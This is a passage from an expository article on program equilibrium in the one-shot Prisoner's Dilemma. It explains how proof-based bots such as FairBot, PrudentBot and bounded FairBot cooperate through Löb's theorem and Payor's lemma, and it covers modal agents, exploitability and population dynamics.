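Even a perfect test of behavioural equivalence would be too strict for some purposes. Suppose Player 2's bot cooperates with every program that Player 1's bot cooperates with, and with one more. The two bots behave differently against that one program, so the test fails and Player 1's bot plays D. But Player 1 has no reason to care how Player 2's bot treats third parties. It would be enough to know that the opponent will play C in this match, and FairBot looks for a proof of that. Other programs replace the yes-or-no comparison with a numerical score of similarity.

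### Strategies that refer to each other's actions

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge also propose checking the opponent's behaviour in the match at hand rather than testing for equivalence. The opponent's program need not be identical, as long as it is "producing a certain behaviour, given my behaviour". They borrow model checking, a technique engineers use to verify that a system with finitely many states meets a specification.

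To keep the checking manageable, they replace general programs with small decision trees. Each branch has a condition on the players' moves, which may include the other player's current or future moves. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy is one condition for playing C, and the player plays D if it fails. An outcome is "coherent" if the condition in each player's strategy holds when that player plays C and fails when that player plays D.

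If both players adopt "I cooperate if the other cooperates", only two outcomes are coherent. Either both play C and both conditions hold, or both play D and neither holds. Since neither player can cooperate alone, neither can get −1.

A player could reword a condition as "I cooperate unless the other fails to cooperate" without changing the coherent outcomes. Spacing and variable names don't matter either, since the analysis depends only on the conditions. But the players have to write their strategies in a special language that is much more limited than Python or C++.

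Other pairs of conditions give anything from no coherent outcome to four:

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Player 1 cooperates | (C,C) |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | (C,C) and (D,D) |
| Both cooperate | At least one cooperates | (C,C), (D,C) and (D,D) |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |
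| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |

In the last row, Player 1 wants to match Player 2's action and Player 2 wants to choose the opposite of Player 1's action, so no pair of actions satisfies both. A single player's condition can also be impossible to satisfy, as with "I cooperate exactly when I defect".

Longer games can have more coherent outcomes. If two players copy each other's current move for ten rounds, they can both cooperate or both defect in each round, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such outcomes.

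There is exactly one coherent outcome if the decisions don't depend on each other in a circle. The proof first works out the actions for decisions that depend on nothing, then for the decisions that depend on those, and so on. This covers all strategies that react only to the past, such as tit-for-tat in a repeated game, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. But in a one-shot game, if two players each cooperate only if the other does, their decisions are circular by design, so the result doesn't apply to the case where it would help most.

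Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. With two players and one round, there are only four outcomes to try, but each further player doubles the number.

Barasz and colleagues describe coherent outcomes as "fixed points" and object that many interesting cases have several of them, or none. The approach therefore doesn't provide an algorithm for choosing an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had anticipated the complaint about numbers. They answer that a game may also have no Nash equilibrium, one or several, and that this doesn't make Nash equilibrium a bad concept. (The comparison requires players to choose their actions without randomising, since every finite game has an equilibrium once they may randomise.)

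The answer is reasonable if coherence only describes which outcomes fit a given pair of strategies, but it is less convincing as a design for a program game. Players in an ordinary game with two equilibria can still choose between them, whereas players in a program game have already submitted their programs, and the computer must get an action from each. The conditions "I cooperate if you do" fit (C,C) and (D,D) equally well, and coherence ignores payoffs, so it gives no reason to prefer the outcome that pays both players 2. The organiser could add a rule that selects the coherent outcome that is best for both players, where there is one, but would also need rules for lopsided cases and for strategies with no coherent outcome.

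## FairBot: cooperating on a proof that the opponent cooperates

FairBot replaces the ambiguous condition "I cooperate if you do" with a condition about proof. It plays C if it finds a proof that the opponent plays C against it, and D otherwise:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA_proves("opponent plays C against me"):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

`PA_proves` stands for a search through every proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Barasz and colleagues named the program FairBot. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with discovering that two FairBots cooperate, even though neither compares the other's source code with its own.

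### Programs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a computer can check it line by line.

PA deals only with numbers, so FairBot has to translate programs into numbers. One way is to give each character a three-digit code and write the codes one after another. The result is called the text's Gödel number. With the codes that most computers use, `if` becomes 105102, and `if` followed by a space becomes 105102032. Each step of a program then corresponds to a calculation, and "this program returns C when it reads that text" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

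Proofs are texts too, so they also have Gödel numbers. "PA proves S" is therefore another statement about numbers: some number encodes a proof of S. Logicians write this as □S. FairBot plays C exactly when

□(the opponent plays C against FairBot).

Barasz and colleagues extend the translation by treating the players themselves as formulas. Each formula has a free variable that is replaced by the opponent's Gödel number. The player cooperates if the resulting formula is true and defects if it is false.

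### Safety depends on the proof system

FairBot plays C only if PA proves that the opponent plays C against FairBot. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the opponent does play C whenever FairBot does. FairBot's owner therefore never gets −1, so FairBot is unexploitable.

FairBot plays D against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It also finds no such proof for CliqueBot, which plays D because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot plays D there too. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although playing D would give it a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

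### Two FairBots

Suppose both players submit FairBots, perhaps written by different people. If PA proves that each plays C, each finds the proof it needs and both play C. If PA proves neither statement, both searches fail and both play D. Either outcome seems possible. Tracing the programs' logic doesn't settle which one occurs, because FairBot 1's action depends on a proof about FairBot 2, whose action depends on a proof about FairBot 1.

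A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. With → for "implies", it states:

if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

The condition □S → S means "if PA proves S, then S is true". Anyone who trusts PA not to prove false statements believes this for every S, even a false one. But Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □S → S only if it can prove S. For example, PA can't prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" unless it proves 0 = 1.

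James Payor, in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, derives the theorem with the help of a self-referential sentence X, which is true exactly when PA proves X → S. The diagonal lemma guarantees that there is such a sentence. Assume that PA proves □S → S, and reason inside PA as follows:

1. Suppose X is true. Then PA proves X → S, by the definition of X.
2. PA also proves X. The truth of X consists in the existence of a certain proof, and PA can check that proof.
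3. From X → S and X, PA proves S. By the assumption □S → S, it follows that S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof of X → S. But X is true exactly when such a proof exists, so X is true, and therefore S is true.

If both players submit the same FairBot text, Löb's theorem applies directly. Let A be the statement "FairBot plays C against itself". FairBot plays C if PA proves A, so □A → A holds by design, and PA can prove this implication. Therefore, PA proves A.

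Barasz and colleagues regard it as "a tidy logical accident" that the two bots are the same here, and they give a second proof for two different implementations. Let A be "FairBot 1 plays C" and B be "FairBot 2 plays C", each against the other. PA proves every line of the following argument:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each bot plays C if PA proves that the other does |
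| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of "A and B" needs only one more step to become a proof of A, or of B |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as S |

PA therefore proves A, which FairBot 2 was searching for, and B, which FairBot 1 was searching for. Both bots play C, and each player gets 2. Since both bots are unexploitable, they also form a program equilibrium.

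The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Two bots that play D if they find a proof that the opponent plays D, and C otherwise, defect against each other by the same five-line argument, with D in place of C. No parallel argument leads two FairBots to (D,D), because FairBot plays D only when there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, and a consistent PA can't prove that a statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, so proving that one has no proof would amount to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

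### After an added space

If Player 2 adds a space to FairBot, the program gets a different Gödel number, which would be enough to make a CliqueBot defect. Player 1's FairBot now looks for a proof that the program with this new number cooperates.

Only line 1 of the proof of cooperation uses the programs. PA can prove that the computer skips the space when it reads the edited text, so PA still proves that the edited bot plays C if □A. Lines 2 to 5 follow as before, and both bots play C.

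The same argument covers all six kinds of change, from spacing to a new programming language, as long as PA can prove that the edited program still follows FairBot's rule. For example, a programmer could rename every variable or search through the proofs in a different order. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that a FairBot written in BASIC, as Howard's CliqueBot was, would cooperate with one specified in recursion theory, as McAfee's was.

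An outdated stored copy harms FairBot less than it harms CliqueBot. If Player 2 edits the program but forgets to update the copy, the edited bot looks for a proof that Player 1's FairBot plays C against the old text. By the argument above, such a proof exists, so the edited bot plays C. PA can verify this, so Player 1's FairBot also plays C, and both players get 2. With CliqueBots, the same mistake gives Player 2 a payoff of −1. However, the edited bot can now be exploited by an opponent that plays C against the old text and D against the new one.

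Cooperation can still fail after a change that makes no difference in practice, because FairBot's proof system must be able to show that the change is harmless. Suppose Player 2 adds a precaution to FairBot that makes it play D if PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, the precaution never takes effect. But to prove that this cautious FairBot plays C, PA would have to prove its own consistency, so Player 1's FairBot finds no proof and plays D. The cautious bot then finds no proof of cooperation either, and both players get 0.

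### Different proof systems

The two players don't have to use the same axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that some system S exists for which Löb's theorem holds, which can prove these facts about the bots, and whose theorems are all provable in both bots' systems.

This allows cooperation between bots whose systems contradict each other. Suppose FairBot 1 uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", and FairBot 2 uses PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". Both systems contain PA, which can serve as S. If PA proves "A and B", then FairBot 1's system proves B and FairBot 2's system proves A, so both bots play C. PA can prove this implication, which is line 4 of the table. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B", and both bots play C.

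An opponent can exploit FairBot 2 because its added axiom is false. Its proof system is consistent if PA is, but it isn't sound. Suppose the opponent submits a program that plays C if PA is inconsistent, and D otherwise. FairBot 2's system proves that this program plays C, so FairBot 2 plays C. The program actually plays D, so FairBot 2 gets −1.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the players' proof systems. A player who is confident that two systems are sound shouldn't have to care which one to use, yet the choice can decide whether the players cooperate. The objection mainly concerns a more general procedure that compares the provable consequences of several actions, but the cautious FairBot shows that it also applies here. If Player 1's FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, it can use the axiom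 that PA is consistent, and the two bots cooperate. Two ordinary FairBots are less sensitive, because their proof systems need only share a common core.

### Behavioural agents and modal agents

Barasz and colleagues define a behavioural agent as a program that treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. PA must prove both the equivalence and the equal treatment.

They also define a class of programs, called modal agents, that includes FairBot. A modal agent's action depends only on provable facts about the opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against particular simpler modal agents. Each modal agent can be described by a formula built from □, "and", "or" and "not". FairBot's formula is □Q, where Q stands for "the opponent plays C against me". Q alone wouldn't be allowed, because every mention of an action must be inside a □. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal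 agents, with formulas that are always true and always false, respectively.

Theorem 4.7 of their paper states that when two modal agents play each other, their actions depend only on their formulas, not on the rest of their source code. The proof inserts each bot's formula into the other's, which produces a statement that refers to itself. If the self-reference is inside a □, a theorem of modal logic guarantees a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, "p if and only if □p" has only one solution, and by Löb's theorem that solution is true. Without the □, the statement becomes "p if and only if p", which holds whether p is true or false. This is why copying the opponent's action left two possible outcomes.

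Theorem 4.8 states that every modal agent is behavioural. Suppose that X is a modal agent, that Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, and that PA proves "Y plays C against X". PA also proves that Y and Z act alike against X, so it proves "Z plays C against X". The argument also works with Y and Z swapped, and with any of the simpler agents that X's formula mentions in place of X. X's action depends only on which of these statements are provable, so X acts the same against Y and Z.

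The two theorems cover different edits. A FairBot with an added space looks for proofs about its new text, so it may act differently from the original against an opponent that reacts to particular texts. If it does, the bots aren't behaviourally equivalent, but they still have the same formula, so by Theorem 4.7 every modal agent treats them alike.

CliqueBot is not a modal agent (Corollary 4.9). Adding a space to its source, but leaving its stored copy unchanged, produces a program that still plays C against the original text and D against every other program. The two programs are therefore behaviourally equivalent, but the original cooperates with itself and defects against the edited version. Because the original treats equivalent opponents differently, it isn't behavioural, and by Theorem 4.8 it can't be modal.

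### Working out a match without searching for proofs

The formulas can be used to calculate the result of a match between modal agents. The method comes from Kripke semantics, which interprets modal logic using "possible worlds". For provability, the worlds can form a chain of numbered stages. At each stage, □S counts as true if S was true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □S counts as true there, even when S is a contradiction. The actions eventually stop changing from one stage to the next, and the bots play those final actions.

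| Stage | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against the cautious FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| 3 and later | C, C | D, D | D, D |

In the first match, both bots play C at stage 0 and therefore at every later stage. In the second, DefectBot's D at stage 0 makes FairBot play D from stage 1 onwards. Against the ordinary FairBot, the cautious FairBot plays D at stage 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. That single D makes the ordinary FairBot play D from stage 1 onwards, which in turn makes the cautious FairBot play D from stage 2 onwards.

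LaVictoire and colleagues report writing a Haskell program that does such calculations efficiently. But it works from the players' formulas, so it can't play against arbitrary source code.

### Payor's condition

Payor proposed a different condition for cooperation. With A for "this bot plays C" and B for "the opponent plays C", his bot plays C exactly when

□(□A → B).

The bot looks for a proof that, if PA proves that the bot cooperates, the opponent will cooperate too. The opponent's decision depends on the bot's own, but the bot avoids circular reasoning by assuming that the opponent will find a proof of the bot's cooperation, instead of working out what the opponent will conclude about it.

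Showing that Payor's bot and FairBot cooperate doesn't require Löb's theorem. FairBot plays C if PA proves A, so □A → B is true by design and easy to prove. Payor's bot finds that proof and plays C. PA can prove that Payor's bot plays C, so FairBot finds that proof and also plays C.

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies Payor's idea to groups. Let S be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □S → S, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Cooperation follows from Payor's lemma, which states that if PA proves □(□S → S) → S, then PA proves S. The proof takes six lines:

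| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → S) | If S is true, it is true under any condition |
| 2 | □S → □(□S → S) | A proof of S, together with line 1, gives a proof of □S → S |
| 3 | □(□S → S) → S | Assumption |
| 4 | □S → S | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□S → S) | Line 4 has just been proved |
| 6 | S | Lines 5 and 3 |

Critch estimates that the route through Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines, including a proof of the theorem itself. Payor's lemma also needs fewer assumptions about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, including many in which □ doesn't mean "provable". This could matter for players who reason with probabilities. Payor became less sure that he had found something new, and wrote towards the end of his post that the central mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem".

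### Several definitions of the same bot

For two players, Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, by an argument given in a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Suppose that Payor's bot plays C. Then PA proves □A → B. PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the bot plays C, so it proves A and hence □A. From □A → B and □A, it proves B. Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, because B then follows from any premise, and so Payor's bot plays C. The bot therefore plays C exactly when □B, which is FairBot's rule.

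As recently as March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented the two as different bots and Payor's as the better one, because its proof of cooperation looks only two possible worlds deep. The author's attempt with the original FairBot went four deep. A follow-up in July was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". The shorter proof is still useful, but it is about the same bot.

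*Is there only one FairBot* (2026) adds a definition from one of Slepnev's posts and finds that it too is equivalent to the one in Barasz and colleagues' paper. The post then conjectures that every unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with itself and refers to no third parties has a formula equivalent to FairBot's, □Q.

A reader who worked on the problem with the language model Claude replied that this is true for formulas with no □ nested inside another. Only four such formulas are unexploitable: DefectBot's, the cautious FairBot's, FairBot's, and that of a bot that plays C only if PA is inconsistent. Of these four bots, only FairBot cooperates with itself.

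The conjecture fails with nested □ signs. The reader's counterexample is □□Q, a bot that plays C if PA proves that PA proves Q, the statement that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, □□Q is true exactly when □Q is, so the two rules give the same result for any given Q. But PA can't prove this equivalence, so another modal agent can treat the two bots differently, just as FairBot treats the cautious version differently from an ordinary FairBot.

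### A definition that no computer can run

If FairBot searched through all proofs in order of length, it would find a proof that the opponent cooperates whenever one exists. No such proof exists for DefectBot, so FairBot would search forever and never return D.

No program, however clever its search, can always work out FairBot's action, because it would then solve the halting problem. Take any machine M that runs without input, and let the opponent be the formula "M halts", which counts as C if true and as D if false. If M halts, there is a proof in PA that lists M's steps. If M never halts, there is no proof in PA that it does, assuming PA is sound. FairBot therefore plays C exactly when M halts.

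This version of FairBot is defined in logic. LaVictoire and colleagues call such agents "computationally intractable" and imagine that the agents can consult an oracle that correctly determines whether a statement is provable. Barasz and colleagues admit to a "bait-and-switch", since they introduce the players as programs and then prove their theorems about formulas. They justify this by noting that versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length. A FairBot that stops after checking all proofs up to some length always halts, and it still cooperates with other such FairBots if the limit is high enough.

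## PrudentBot, JustBot and opponents that react to particular source text

FairBot's proofs are about what programs do, so adding a space to one of two FairBots doesn't change how they play each other. Other opponents may still react to the space. For example, a text-matcher stores a copy of one particular FairBot and plays C if the opponent's text is identical to that copy and D otherwise, so it defects against the same FairBot with an added space. It can also exploit a program that behaves exactly as FairBot does.

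### JustBot

Barasz and colleagues call that program JustBot. It plays C if it finds a proof that the opponent plays C against FairBot, and D otherwise:

```
def JustBot(opponent):
    if PA_proves("opponent plays C against FairBot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

JustBot and FairBot both search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, since the "me" in FairBot's rule is FairBot itself. They therefore play the same action against every opponent, and PA can prove this, so they are behaviourally equivalent. They differ only in that JustBot contains FairBot's text, while FairBot refers to its own.

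| Player 1 submits | Player 1's program plays | The text-matcher plays | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| JustBot | C | D | −1 | 3 |
| FairBot with an added space | D | D | 0 | 0 |

JustBot loses to the text-matcher because it checks how its opponent plays against FairBot rather than against JustBot. The text-matcher plays C against FairBot, so JustBot finds its proof and plays C. But JustBot's text doesn't match the stored copy, so the text-matcher plays D. The FairBot with an added space searches for a proof that the text-matcher plays C against this altered version, finds none and plays D, so its owner loses only the gains from cooperation.

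Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a JustBot that has arisen naturally, but a careless edit can produce one. A FairBot with an outdated stored copy of its own source code follows JustBot's rule and can be exploited, as can a CliqueBot with the same fault.

No modal agent can exploit JustBot. Suppose JustBot plays C against a modal agent Z. FairBot is behaviourally equivalent to JustBot, so it also plays C against Z. Since FairBot is unexploitable, Z must play C against FairBot. Modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent programs alike, so Z also plays C against JustBot. This argument does not apply to the text-matcher, which treats the two programs differently. JustBot is therefore safe in a tournament that admits only modal agents, but an ordinary program game admits other programs too.

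### No program does best against every opponent

For any program X, there is an opponent Y that plays D if the other program's text is exactly X's, and C otherwise. A player who submits X gets at most 0 against Y, while a player who submits DefectBot gets 3. If X is itself DefectBot, a DefectBot with an extra space gets 3. So no program can get the highest available payoff against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues compare this with earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning, who also studied games between machines that can read each other's code.

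Y is a terrible program to submit because it cooperates with almost every version of DefectBot. One might want to exclude opponents that react to particular source text as unfair, and ask which program does best against the rest. In the AXRP interview, Filan compares this to a problem in decision theory. Whatever method a person uses to make decisions, someone could punch everyone who uses that method and give everyone else a million dollars. Oesterheld thinks most people would agree that a fair test should depend on what people choose, not on how they choose it. He adds that even this condition probably isn't enough.

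TrollBot plays C if PA proves that the opponent plays C against DefectBot, and D otherwise. It is a modal agent, so it reacts only to behaviour, but the behaviour it rewards is a mistake. A program that plays C against DefectBot is exploitable by definition, so every unexploitable program gets 0 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2.

Barasz and colleagues generalise the example. If two modal agents act differently against some third modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Its programmer can choose either of the two actions and make the agent cooperate only with opponents that take that action against the third agent. So whenever two modal agents behave differently, each does worse than the other against at least one opponent.

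Some opponents cause trouble even though they aren't designed to reward or punish anything. The cautious FairBot, which plays D if PA is inconsistent, is the first in a series of programs called WaitFairBot. Each later one accepts proofs in a stronger system than the one before, and plays D if that system is inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues state, but omit the long proof, that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot beyond some point in the series. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against every WaitFairBot.

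### Drift in a population of FairBots

FairBot also has a weakness against CooperateBot, a much simpler opponent, because it cooperates instead of exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against readers who might find this generosity attractive. A person with a cold could think of the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Much of the world is like CooperateBot in that it doesn't respond to predictions of anyone's behaviour.

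The tolerance may also do harm over time. Imagine a large population in which programs play each other at random and those with higher payoffs spread. If nearly everyone is a FairBot, a CooperateBot gets 2 in every match, just as the FairBots do, so selection doesn't remove it and the share of CooperateBots can grow by chance. A DefectBot that joins the population gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population, the DefectBot averages 3c, which exceeds the others' 2 once c is above two thirds.

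In an online discussion of FairBot, one critic argued that CliqueBots don't have this problem. The critic calls an equilibrium stable if, when one player starts to submit a different program with a small probability q, that player is strictly worse off and the other player still has no better program to switch to.

Two CliqueBots pass this test. If Player 1 submits a different program with probability q, Player 1's average payoff is at most 2(1 − q), which is less than the 2 from always submitting CliqueBot. Player 2 still gets at least 2(1 − q) by keeping CliqueBot, but would get at most 3q by switching, since Player 1's CliqueBot defects against every other text. Keeping CliqueBot is therefore better for Player 2 as long as q is below 2/5.

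Two FairBots fail both tests. Player 1 can submit CooperateBot instead of FairBot with probability q and still get 2. Player 2 could then raise its average payoff from 2 to 2 + q by submitting a program that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot.

The argument doesn't show that a population of FairBots would end in universal defection, as the critic expected. A population of DefectBots fails the same tests, since a FairBot also gets 0 against a DefectBot and gets 2 against another FairBot. DefectBots earn more than FairBots only while there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as FairBots. CooperateBots lose 1 in every match with a DefectBot and FairBots don't, so the ratio shifts back towards FairBots as DefectBots spread. Universal defection becomes likely only if the FairBots die out first, as they might in a small population.

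Requiring every deviation to be strictly worse is also strange here. If cooperation survives an added space, a player can add one and still get 2, so only brittle cooperation can meet the requirement. The critic allows for this by extending the argument to bots that accept a family of equivalent texts, such as those that compare normal forms. Programs in the family may replace one another, but the family resists invasion by other programs. All its members defect against DefectBot, so it doesn't matter which of them become common. FairBot's tolerance is more dangerous because it extends to a program that cooperates with everyone.

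### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues' answer to CooperateBot is PrudentBot, which keeps FairBot's condition and adds a check on how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if (PA_proves("opponent plays C against me")
            and PA1_proves("opponent plays D against DefectBot")):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

`PA1_proves` searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds PA's consistency as an axiom. The condition PrudentBot shares with FairBot makes it unexploitable if PA is sound. The DefectBot check stops PrudentBot from cooperating with opponents that cooperate with everyone.

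| Opponent | PrudentBot plays | Opponent plays | PrudentBot's owner gets | Opponent's owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | 3 | −1 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 0 | 0 |

The DefectBot check needs PA+1 because even FairBot would fail it in PA. FairBot plays D against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot plays C. PA proves that DefectBot plays D, so a proof of the opposite would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects. A PrudentBot that used PA for both searches would therefore defect against FairBot, and against its own copies for the same reason.

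Using PA+1 for the DefectBot check reduces the match between PrudentBot and FairBot to one between two FairBots. PA can verify that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, which is the same test FairBot applies to its opponents. Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation, as before. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

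Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot exploit CooperateBot without considering a third party such as DefectBot, if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. In that case, FairBot provably plays C in return. CooperateBot also provably plays C, so an agent that looks only at the opponent's action against itself has the same information about both and must treat them alike.

PrudentBot is also a modal agent, so it survives the same changes of spacing, variable names and programming language as FairBot, but it tolerates fewer changes to the logic. FairBot cooperates with the bot □□Q, which looks for a proof that PA proves the opponent's cooperation, but PrudentBot doesn't, as a reader points out in a comment on *Is there only one FairBot*. To prove that □□Q defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Both players therefore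 get 0. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system for the DefectBot check would admit more cooperators at no risk. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, is strong enough to admit □□Q.

Exploiting CooperateBot can also be a mistake, as Oesterheld explains on the AXRP podcast. Suppose Player 2 tosses a coin and submits either CooperateBot or a program that plays C only if the opponent provably cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other program, averaging 1.5, while FairBot gets 2 from each. Player 1 could still cooperate with CooperateBot and exploit the second program, so Oesterheld imagines a longer list in which each program checks how the opponent treats the one before it. He thinks such schemes are a reason to be cautious about exploiting CooperateBot when the opponent knows the literature. In an ordinary tournament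 he would mostly exploit CooperateBots, because he guesses that about 30% of the entries wouldn't do anything useful.

### When modelling the opponent costs something

FairBot and CooperateBot get the same payoff in a population of FairBots only if proof search does not reduce a player's payoff. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Scott Garrabrant studied a version of the game that subtracts a small amount m from a player's payoff for each level of depth in its program. Depth is the number of layers of "PA proves that ..." in the program's rule. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, and FairBot has depth 1. PrudentBot has depth 2, because "PA+1 proves S" means "PA proves that S holds if PA is consistent", and consistency is itself a claim about proofs.

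Even a tiny penalty m ends the equilibrium between two FairBots. Each gets 2 − m, but either player could get 2 by submitting CooperateBot instead. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. PrudentBot doesn't restore the equilibrium, because a player facing it gains m by submitting FairBot instead. If each player must choose one of these four programs, the only equilibrium is mutual DefectBot. Garrabrant believes this holds for all modal agents but hasn't proved it.

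The outlook is better if players choose their programs at random. With the payoffs used here, there is an equilibrium in which each player submits

- CooperateBot with probability m,
- PrudentBot with probability m/3,
- FairBot with probability 1 − 4m/3.

For m = 0.03, the mixture is 3% CooperateBot, 1% PrudentBot and 96% FairBot. FairBot cooperates with everyone in this mixture and gets 2 − 0.03 = 1.97. CooperateBot has no deduction but gets −1 against PrudentBot, so it averages 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.97. PrudentBot loses 0.06 to its deduction but gets an extra 1 against CooperateBot, so it averages 2 + 0.03 − 0.06 = 1.97. All three programs get the same average payoff, which is also what two FairBots would each get. Garrabrant's own game gives 1 for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator, which changes PrudentBot's share to m/2 and FairBot's to 1 − 3m/2.

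He also shows that no other modal agent does better against this mixture. PrudentBot already takes the best action against each of the three programs, so a rival could do better only by taking those same actions at a lower cost. No program of depth 1 can do this, because none can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

Garrabrant reads the equilibrium as a chain of free riders. CooperateBots avoid the effort of checking for defectors, and FairBots avoid the effort of punishing those who don't check. The chain stops at PrudentBot, and no further program is needed to punish the FairBots, because PrudentBot's gains from CooperateBots make up for its extra modelling.

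This equilibrium isn't stable either. In Garrabrant's simulations of a large population, small disturbances grew slowly, and almost every starting mixture of the four programs led to a large cycle. FairBots were nearly the whole population most of the time. CooperateBots gradually became common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots remained very rare. However, a population made up almost entirely of DefectBots is stable, because a few FairBots meet each other too rarely to make up for the utility they lose by modelling opponents. Garrabrant presents the post as a first draft that needs checking, and he
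 supports the instability and the cycle with simulations, not proofs.

CliqueBots would fare differently even if players also had to pay to compare texts. A player who removed the comparison to save money would change the program's text, so every remaining CliqueBot would defect against that player. Exact matching excludes free riders for the same reason it excludes programs with an extra space.

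### Exploitable programs that pass PrudentBot's test

PrudentBot answers part of the critic's objection. A CooperateBot in a population of PrudentBots gets −1 per match instead of 2, so it can't spread unnoticed. But if bots lose no points for modelling their opponents, a FairBot gets 2 in that population, and FairBots could replace the PrudentBots by chance and then let CooperateBots spread. Any remaining PrudentBots would exploit the CooperateBots and multiply, as in Garrabrant's cycle. If none remained, the original problem would return.

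The critic also complained that PrudentBots fail to punish most exploitable programs. A simple example is a program that plays D against DefectBot's exact text and C against every other text. PrudentBot plays C against it because PA proves that it cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. The program gets 2 and could spread through a population of PrudentBots. A DefectBot with one extra space would then get 3 from every copy of this program.

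Oesterheld finds PrudentBot's check "hacky" because it tests how the opponent treats DefectBot, when PrudentBot needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected. In the interview, he and Filan consider a program that first looks for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. It would exploit both CooperateBot and the program that singles out DefectBot's text. They don't settle whether it would cooperate with its own copies. To prove that a copy cooperates, it may have to prove that the copy finds no proof in favour of defecting, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

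## FairBot with a limit on proof length

FairBot and PrudentBot may have to search through proofs forever, so no computer can run them in a real program game. Bounded FairBot gives up at some point. It has a limit k and considers only proofs of at most k characters:

```
def BoundedFairBot(opponent):
    if proves_within(k, "opponent plays C against me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Critch analysed this program in a 2016 paper and published a journal version in 2019. He measures proof length in characters instead of lines because a proof with only three lines can still be too long for any computer to store.

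Critch and colleagues give very simple code for the search, which goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. Like the original FairBot, the program is unexploitable for any k if the proof system is sound.

A low limit prevents the bot from proving some true statements. No proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits into ten characters, so with k = 10 the bot plays D against CooperateBot and its owner gets 3. With a large k it finds a proof and plays C.

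### Why two copies cooperate

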